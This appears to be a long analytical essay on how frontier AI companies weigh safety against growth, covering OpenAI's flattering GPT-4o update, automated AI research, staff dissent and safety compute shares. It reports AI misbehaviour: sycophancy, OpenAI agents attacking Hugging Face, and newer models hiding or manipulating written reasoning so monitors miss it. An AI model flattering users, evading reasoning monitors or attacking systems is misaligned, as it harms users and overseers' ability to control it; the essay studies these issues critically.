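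Anthropic gives each new model a task that suits this kind of scoring particularly well. The model has to make a small AI training program run as fast as possible without failing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. (The size of the gain depends on how wasteful the original program was, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.)

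Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, confirms in *An Alien Mind* that current methods improve skills faster when they are easy to measure. Holmström and Milgrom found the same bias in workers paid for measured results. Pachocki also says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research by concentrating on it, but does not make this a priority because automated AI research seems more urgent. So a model can do very well in mathematics even if its developer did not put mathematics first, because some of the improvement comes from general methods that happen to work well there.

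Feasibility explains less about the skills that are hard to measure, because companies decide which tests to build. A developer that wants its model to be honest with users can assign people to measure honesty. OpenAI had not done enough of this when it updated ChatGPT in April 2025.

### An update that flattered users

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several weighted reward signals. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes in the update together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

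Training can produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody wants one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main training signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the combined score, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.58. If they make up 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.68.

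OpenAI's standard tests of the new version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, the users who got HH liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, four of whom said that users with HH were also more likely to come back every day. The product team had made the rate of return an important measure of success.

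The objections came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI, however, says that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) during hands-on testing. In both accounts, managers knew of some objection but released the update because of how users had responded. OpenAI has since said this was "the wrong call".

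The release reached all users by Friday 25 April. Complaints began at once, and on Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, from late March, and this took about a day. Altman publicly acknowledged that the March version was also too flattering, but OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

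OpenAI could have caught the problem with the science available at the time. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI had already identified sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems, but had not included their work in its pre-release checks. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that ten days before the update, OpenAI had removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assessed before releasing a model.

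After the episode, OpenAI promised to let problems of this kind block a release even when it could not measure them precisely. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating, and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold. In October ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the memo linked to his announcement set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI still went ahead with plans to retire GPT-4o altogether on 13 February 2026, despite protests from users who remained attached to it (Fortune, 2026). The company gave up some of its users' affection to make the product safer, while continuing to pursue growth in daily use.

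Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. According to Remember Who Did What, a Japanese website that records AI incidents, they concern six adults and a teenager, four of whom died by suicide. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October 2026. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that eight states sued separately that month, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. OpenAI replied that it had added parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. The suits cover far more than version HH, which was available for only a few days, so an account of its release isn't enough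 to decide them.

Lawsuits may also change which products are profitable. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the states sued after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. A company that cared only about money would consider a payment of that size before making a chatbot more habit-forming.

### Video, robots and housework

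Critics of AI often complain that people wanted machines to do the housework and leave them time for art, but the companies automated art first. OpenAI's video app, Sora, seems a good example.

OpenAI showed its first Sora model in early 2024. At the end of September 2025 it released the Sora app, which let users put themselves into short AI-generated videos and share them. The company hoped to win some of the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that short videos attract on TikTok and Instagram, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. In December Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for it and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

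But by January downloads had fallen 45%, and on 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the Disney deal ended before any money changed hands. At the staff meeting where it announced the closure, OpenAI also said that Altman would hand oversight of safety and security to other executives so that he could focus on raising capital and securing data centres.

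In TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*, Altman says OpenAI needed Sora's compute for "automated researchers" and next-generation AI models and agents. The Wall Street Journal reported, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* repeats, that the resources would go to more profitable investments. Axios adds that Sora was unprofitable and had created legal risks, since people used it to make unauthorised videos of public figures. All of these reasons could be true. The app was losing money and users, so closing it would have made sense even for a company with no interest in automated research.

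Data for art is much easier to collect than data for housework. People have put huge amounts of writing, pictures and video online, and developers can train models on them. There is no comparable record of how hard a hand should grip a wet plate, or of how a shirt moves as someone folds it. A robot can collect such data only by attempting the task, and each attempt takes time and may break something. A coding agent can make thousands of attempts at once on copies of the same program. Developers can also train robots in simulation, but cloth, water and cluttered rooms are difficult to simulate well.

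OpenAI closed its robotics project, along with others, to concentrate on GPT-3, its language model of 2020, even though Altman says the robotics work was "working well". Pachocki describes a general policy behind such decisions, in which OpenAI saw consistent returns from using more compute from about 2017 and increasingly directed its research toward a few areas where that would continue, including language. Household robots would have been useful to more people than a better text predictor, but the company expected faster progress from text.

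Work on video can also help robotics. A model that generates a convincing video of a falling cup has to represent something about how objects move, and a robot could use such a representation to plan. OpenAI told Axios that Sora's research team would continue to work on simulating the physical world to advance robotics. So the complaint is weak against research on video models, but it is stronger against the Sora app, because the difficulty of robotics did not require OpenAI to build a social network.

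### Automating AI research

The "automated researchers" that Altman prioritized are AI systems that do AI research. A company that takes this far enough will have a system that can design and train its own successor, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic are both working toward this point, but neither has reached it.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman set deadlines in October 2025 for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the September deadline. OpenAI defines an "intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 system would also work under human supervision, but Kahn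 (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, expects it to set its own research questions.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. This figure measures how long the agents ran, and some of that time may have produced nothing useful, though Kahn describes it as three days of research output. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents did very little high-level planning.

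As of May 2026, Anthropic was writing more than 80% of its new code with Claude. It has published several measures of how much this helps, with caveats.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | More code is not always better code |
| Output as 130 research staff estimated it | Typically 4 times what they would manage without AI | Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower |
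| Choice of the next step in a research session | Claude's choice beat the researcher's 64% of the time | Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had taken a detour; where the researcher had chosen well, Claude won only about 20% of the time |

These gains do not multiply the speed of research by the same amount, because people still do part of the work. Computer scientists call the rule Amdahl's law:

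overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share left to people + share automated ÷ speed-up of that share)

If agents take over 80% of the work and do it ten times as fast, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could make it only 5 times as fast, unless people handed over more of the remaining 20%. The work left to people is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where engineers cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

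All three explanations apply to automated research. It is feasible to attempt because much of research consists of writing code and running experiments that a computer can score. It should also be profitable. Mowshowitz calls it Anthropic's core business plan, and Pachocki says that OpenAI directs its research toward self-improvement because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". Leaders also hope it will bring large benefits. In Mostly Human's *The Power and Responsibility of Sam Altman*, Altman describes a future in which automated researchers might compress a decade of scientific discovery into a year. OpenAI adds that an automated researcher could work on safety and help build defences against dangerous AI.

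Critics object that automated research brings on the danger the companies warn about, because safety research may never catch up if models improve one another faster than people can learn to control them. OpenAI admits it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Anthropic warns that the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a joint statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control it. Its signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

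Pachocki also reports that one of OpenAI's main safety methods is becoming less reliable. The company monitors the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning and are better at manipulating what they write. He still thinks there is a strong argument for training much smarter models quickly, because the world will need them to defend against other AI. Kahn calls this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI.

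The argument is not circular if other developers would build dangerous models anyway, because a company could then reasonably want defences stronger than its rivals' weapons. But it weakens as more of the danger comes from the company's own models, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier. It also supports training strong models for defence more directly than it supports having models design their successors. Pachocki's stated reason for directing research toward self-improvement is the competitive one, and he says he does not think greatly accelerating AI research is right for the field as a whole.

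OpenAI's response to the attack shows how much demand for compute a company's research creates. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Then on 7 August it restricted work on its new model, Astra, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the training that OpenAI analysed, the compute used for Astra fell by 59.2% over the following week, but researchers moved work to other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction. The restriction may well have made Astra safer to work on, but it hardly reduced the total amount of training.

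The hope that automated research will solve safety depends on whether safety problems can be scored as easily as coding problems. Anthropic tested this in April 2026 by studying whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers measured the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people worked on the problem for about a week and closed 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute.

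That is impressive evidence that agents can do safety research, but the researchers had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Many safety questions, such as whether a model will still behave well when it believes nobody is watching, have no agreed score. If models improve fastest at tasks that computers can check, automated research will probably speed up capability research more than safety research. To prevent this, a company would have to assign its agents and their supervisors to problems where progress is slower and harder to demonstrate.

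## How much do staff beliefs and culture decide?

A company that wants to do more safety research needs people who are able and willing to do it. Very few researchers know how to train a frontier model, and any of them could easily get a job at a rival. Their beliefs about AI can therefore affect what a company does, even when its executives and investors would prefer something else.

### Why researchers have power

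Curi (2026) writes in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the best researchers are "in extraordinarily short supply". Competition for them pushed a few pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Top researchers also get favourable vesting schedules (which set when employees come to own their shares) and considerable freedom to criticise the industry in public. Kahn and Goldman (2026) report in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up valued at $12 billion, lost several key employees to OpenAI within about a week in January 2026.

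An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their top researchers. If the investor is right, even a company that didn't care about safety would fund some safety research to keep its researchers, just as it pays them high salaries. That research could make AI safer without showing what the executives believe.

Staff don't always use their power in favour of caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he was chief executive again within a week. Many of them owned shares that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed.

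Automation may also weaken researchers' influence, because companies will depend on fewer people as agents take over more of the research. Researchers who want to slow down automated research probably have more influence now than they will if the automation succeeds.

### What ties them to a company

Shares are the most obvious tie between staff and their company. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months and would have received his first shares after six, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). Most people who leave over safety have stayed longer and presumably keep the shares that have already vested. This lowers the financial cost of leaving, but they still have a financial interest in the company's growth. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

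Confidentiality makes it hard for staff to warn the public convincingly. A researcher who thinks an unreleased model is dangerous can give a vague warning, which outsiders can't check, or give details and risk being fired.

Researchers also need compute, and those who leave for a university lose access to the largest clusters of chips and to the company's unreleased models. This matters even to people who only want to study safety, because some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models.

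The beliefs of a frontier developer's staff depend partly on who is willing to work there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 researchers, 400 of whom are very worried about AI. If 20% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others leave each year, and the company hires nobody, the worried share falls from 40% to 32% in three years without anyone changing their mind. Hiring can have the opposite effect. Worried researchers are probably more likely to apply to Anthropic than to its rivals because of its reputation for caution.

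### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI lost several of its best-known safety researchers in 2024. In April, according to Silicon UK, it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI more intelligent than themselves. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares his remark with later warnings. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had never received all the compute the company promised it in 2023. Another safety expert, Miles Brundage, left in October, as Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*.

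OpenAI later disbanded its AGI readiness and mission alignment teams too. In the summer of 2026, soon after it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, it broke up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. Other teams took over the work, with separate groups responsible for areas such as cybersecurity and biological risks, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which relays a Financial Times report. Brockman said the change would produce "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

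That could be true, because a safety researcher who works alongside the people building a model can find problems earlier and fix them more easily. But the researcher may also report to a manager with a launch date to meet, and may find it harder to object than someone on an independent team would. OpenAI still has a safety committee on its board and an internal advisory group on safety. Whether the reorganisation made OpenAI less careful depends mostly on whether these bodies can and will stop a release. Still, this was the fourth such team that OpenAI had disbanded in little more than two years, and people with long-term safety projects there have good reason to doubt that their teams will last.

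### A letter that the executives signed too

In July 2026, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing down if that becomes necessary. They wanted the world to be able to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", that is, to limit how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

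According to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), the letter had 1,134 signatories when it came out, and the number later passed 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and several other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. Leike, who by then worked at Anthropic, also signed.

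None of the signatories asked for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option to pause later, with support from a third party.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so it was not a revolt. An employee risked little by signing something that the chief executive or chief scientist had also signed. As the race models suggest, a company can sincerely want a rule that slows everyone down without being willing to slow down alone. But the letter shows that concern about automated research extends beyond safety teams, because several signatories run the research that makes models more capable.

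### A resignation and three endorsements

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns* that Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff did understand the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they didn't trust any rival to be as responsible.

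Three safety researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported much of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. He later clarified that he considered today's models low risk and was worried about future systems that improve themselves, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

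Neither company immediately answered requests for comment, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Amodei did reply, writing "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo's (2026) blog post *I Agree With Jacob*. On 12 September he called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk said they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that Altman had expressed alarm a few days before Coxon resigned, so Coxon can't have been the only cause.

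Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said. He gave up his Anthropic shares two months early, which he would be unlikely to do just to advertise the company. His resignation is weaker evidence that Anthropic had done anything careless. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners.

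Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024. Lichtenberg argues that the difference may reflect public anger about data centres, or people repeating a claim because others are. We can't judge from the number of views whether Coxon was right.

### What researchers changed, and three dismissals

In an article published on 2 October, Curi described researchers who had gained unusual influence over their employers. Curi cited researchers and other employees, an OpenAI investor, and unnamed sources in and around the companies and the US government, but did not say how many people were interviewed.

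Some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised a political group that supports the AI industry, and Brockman dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. Researchers and other employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation. The company backed an Illinois bill requiring more transparency and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. OpenAI replied that it has a lot of internal debate but ultimately bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology. Curi also notes that executives were responding to a public backlash and to safety incidents. Staff pressure probably contributed, but it is impossible to say how much.

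All of these changes concern politics. OpenAI can drop a political donation, or support a law that is likely to pass anyway, without any loss to its research. Asking it to give up a training run or delay its best product would be a much harder test of researchers' influence.

The day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI confirmed it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) identifies them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety and had been posting about the dangers of AI. Three weeks earlier, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

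Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to help investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the reason given to her was that she had accessed an executive's email.

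Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller account in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Wang had been given access to the recruiting inbox and had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Korbak and Balesni said they had worked within OpenAI's policies while the company was still writing rules for such investigations. All three denied leaking a story about how hard it was to monitor Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model at the time.

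OpenAI said that each of the three fired researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also gave NPR an internal memo for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In the memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators and preserving people's ability to monitor models.

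OpenAI has not published details of the violations, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company might dismiss these three to silence its critics, but a company that takes safety seriously also has to protect secrets, because stolen models or methods could be dangerous. The way OpenAI handled the dismissals is more clearly a problem. If safety staff don't know which conversations could get them fired, some will stop having them, and their silence will be weaker evidence that all is well. OpenAI could answer part of the criticism by keeping Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators more access.

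### Fears about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

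OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down even at a cost. It said it had already delayed pretraining for one recent model to improve security.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, so one disgruntled employee probably did not invent the dispute. But the sources may not be typical of staff, because alarmed employees have more reason to contact a journalist than employees who think things are going well. The article does not report how many people hold each view.

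### What a survey could add

A survey can capture the views of people who would never sign a letter or speak to a journalist, if enough of them reply. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers, and the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI.

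Only about 17% of the researchers invited to take that survey responded. If half of them gave an answer of 5% or more, the share of everyone invited who held that view could be anywhere from about 9% to about 92%, depending on what the others thought. The extremes are very unlikely, but the low response rate makes the true share uncertain. AI Impacts ran the survey before ChatGPT existed, and most of the people it invited did not work for frontier developers. The 2024 survey that Alexander cites has the same limitation, since its respondents were mostly academics.

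To learn what one company's staff believe, a researcher would need an anonymous survey of all of them, with separate results for safety researchers, capability researchers, product teams and managers. A company-wide average could hide a large disagreement between the people who test models and the people who decide when to release them.

### Does a worried staff mean a worried company?

Many people inside OpenAI and Anthropic, including Anthropic's chief executive, think their work is dangerous. Employees say so even though it does them some harm, which is hard to explain if the companies invented the danger for publicity.

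A company may not act on its staff's fears. Researchers can warn that a model is unsafe, but executives decide whether to release it. Product teams have their own targets, which outweighed staff objections when OpenAI released the flattering version of ChatGPT. Shareholders, including many employees, want growth.

The evidence about executives is mixed. Marks wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", but some employees in November's report thought executives underestimated the danger. Both could be right if senior researchers are the most worried and the people who run the business are less so. The two claims may also be about different companies.

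Worried staff are common in companies with very different attitudes to safety, because every frontier developer hires from the same small group of experts. Suppose that 80% of safety-minded companies and 60% of indifferent ones have many worried researchers. If a company is equally likely to be either kind, learning that it has many worried researchers raises the probability that it is safety-minded only from 50% to 57%. An observer would learn more by finding out what happened the last time researchers and product managers disagreed about a release.

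### Are the people who stay unworried?

The opposite inference is that employees who really feared a catastrophe would quit. It relies on revealed preference, which means working out what people want from what they choose. This works only if the observer knows what alternatives people thought they had.

Hubinger is a counterexample, since he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade and still works at Anthropic. Balesni gave a similar estimate while he was at OpenAI, and he left only because the company fired him. Leo Gao, another OpenAI researcher, wrote beside his signature on the July letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Someone who believes this may expect that resigning would only replace a worried employee with a less worried one.

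A safety researcher who fears a catastrophe can have a strong reason to stay at a frontier AI developer. For example, a researcher might think the chance of catastrophe is 10% and that their own work reduces it by a hundredth of a percentage point. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that work would save 800,000 lives on average. But a researcher with valuable shares in the company has a motive to overestimate this benefit.

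If someone's work makes models more capable and *raises* the risk by the same amount, the same arithmetic gives them an equally strong reason to leave, unless they think a replacement would do the work just as quickly or that their company's lead makes everyone safer. Coxon did this kind of work and left the industry. Leike worked on safety and moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, so his departure reflected his view of OpenAI rather than a refusal to work for any frontier AI company.

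## How much of the companies' research is about safety, and what does the share show?

In July 2023, OpenAI promised Jan Leike's safety team a fifth of the compute the company had at the time. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute.

A company's spending on safety research seems a better guide to its priorities than its public statements, because compute used for safety can't be used for anything else. But companies have published few figures on this spending, and each one depends on what the company counts as safety and what total it divides by. Outside observers have counted research papers, which are easier to find but are a less direct measure of what the company does.

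### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its superalignment team and gave it four years to finish its work. With the announcement, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured *to date*, over four years, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). People often remember this narrower pledge as 20% of OpenAI's compute.

The difference is large because OpenAI has grown so fast. Its spending on compute has been rising about threefold a year. If its computing power had grown at the same rate from 100 chips in mid-2023, it would have had 2,700 chips by mid-2026, and the 20 chips it had promised would have been 0.7% of the total. OpenAI could have kept its word in full while spending less than a hundredth of its compute on superalignment. (If "secured" also covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the promise was more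 generous than this.)

It seems that OpenAI did not keep its promise. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about six people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's compute never came close to 20%. These refusals are better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the promise was. OpenAI gave up very little by making the promise, but each request forced managers to choose between safety research and other uses of the same chips. The managers may have doubted that the team could make good use of more compute, and outsiders can't judge whether it could without seeing the requests.

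The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that other teams took over the work when it disbanded this one. To check this, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI divides its compute. OpenAI has published some related figures, such as how far training of its Astra model fell during the restriction in August 2026, but a change in one model's training doesn't show how much compute goes to safety. In November 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) still urged frontier companies to start reporting how they split compute between AI research, safety research and customers, and to let outside auditors check the reports.

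### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic has published figures showing that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety research, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic measures compute because it shows where developers are concentrating their efforts and is, in the company's words, "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026).

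Anthropic calls the 6% a conservative estimate because it defined safety research narrowly. It left out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are models that check for misuse. IT之家 also gives a share of about 12% for the part of Anthropic's research that relies on AI.

Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure the company's whole effort. If each capability researcher used four times as much compute as each safety researcher, a company with 20% of its researchers working on safety would use only about 6% of its research compute on safety.

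A company could report 6% whether it gave its safety researchers all the compute they asked for or repeatedly turned them down. Anthropic's safety researchers probably don't get everything they could use. In its filing, quoted by Gan, Anthropic says that its researchers and customers draw on "a single, fungible pool" of compute, and that demand for it has usually exceeded supply. The 6% would be much easier to interpret if Anthropic published both how much compute its safety teams requested and how much they got.

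A share measured over a single week can also be misleading. If safety research uses 6 units of compute every week and capability research uses 94, the safety share is 6%. If a large training run then ends and capability research drops to 44 units for a week, the share doubles to 12%, even though the safety teams' work hasn't changed.

The share is even smaller if we divide by all of Anthropic's compute, including what it uses to serve customers. If research and development took 65% of the total, for example, safety research would take about 4%. Both percentages would be correct, so two companies' shares are comparable only if both use the same denominator. Anthropic calls its measurements a prototype and says that comparing companies would require a common method and independent checks. It plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor the figures.

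### Where to draw the line

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for a common method. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, classify the jobs, publish the totals and have an auditor verify them. Any compute that improves capabilities would count as capability compute, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to help with any of these.

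An example disclosure illustrates the result. Capability research takes 64% of the company's compute, other research 4%, customers 19% and safeguard classifiers 4%, while 7% sits idle. The remaining 2% serves customers but produces data that the company later trains on, so it also counts toward capability. The 4% for other research is about 6% of research compute, which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure.

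Dean and Larsen admit that they can't give a crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. They think this matters little as long as a company can't hide work with large effects on capability under another label. To discourage that, they suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects from outside the capability category, chosen at random and weighted by the compute they used. If a company had mislabelled 10% of that compute, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelled work from the company's own description.

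These rules serve Dean and Larsen's proposal to slow AI down by limiting capability compute. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself) by about a year. A company under such a cap would have a strong reason to call its capability research something else. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer another definition for the same purpose, and they say they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI.

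That makes sense for enforcing a limit, but the definitions are poor measures of how much a company cares about safety, because they leave out safety work that also improves the product. A company that cares about safety may do a lot of that work.

An invented example shows how much the definition can matter. A company uses 1,000 units of compute for research in a month.

| Work | Compute | Counts if it must not help capability at all | Counts if safety is the main purpose | Counts if it makes models safer |
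|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying whether models hide their aims | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing for dangerous behaviour, with results that also help train better models | 30 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training agents to follow instructions more faithfully | 90 | No | No | Yes |
| Everything else | 850 | No | No | No |
| **Safety share** | | **3%** | **6%** | **15%** |

The company could honestly report any of the three percentages, but a supporter would choose 15% and a critic 3%.

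It can also be unclear for years whether a project counts as safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on why companies withhold safety findings, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce the answers that people prefer. Researchers developed it to make models behave as people intended, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell, which brought the companies money for more capability research. People still disagree about whether it made the world safer overall.

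In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities tested whether progress on safety was sometimes just progress on capability. They scored a large set of models for general capability, using standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked how closely those scores tracked the models' results on tests that researchers were using to measure safety. The match was close for many of the safety tests. For instance, more capable models generally did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A company that trained a larger model could therefore report an improvement in safety without having done any safety research.

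A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, even if the improvement correlates with capability. But the improvement is weak evidence of concern about safety, because a company that cared only about capability would have achieved it too. The models in the study are now old, and some safety tests didn't show this correlation even then, so the result doesn't discredit every safety score that a company publishes today.

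### Counting papers

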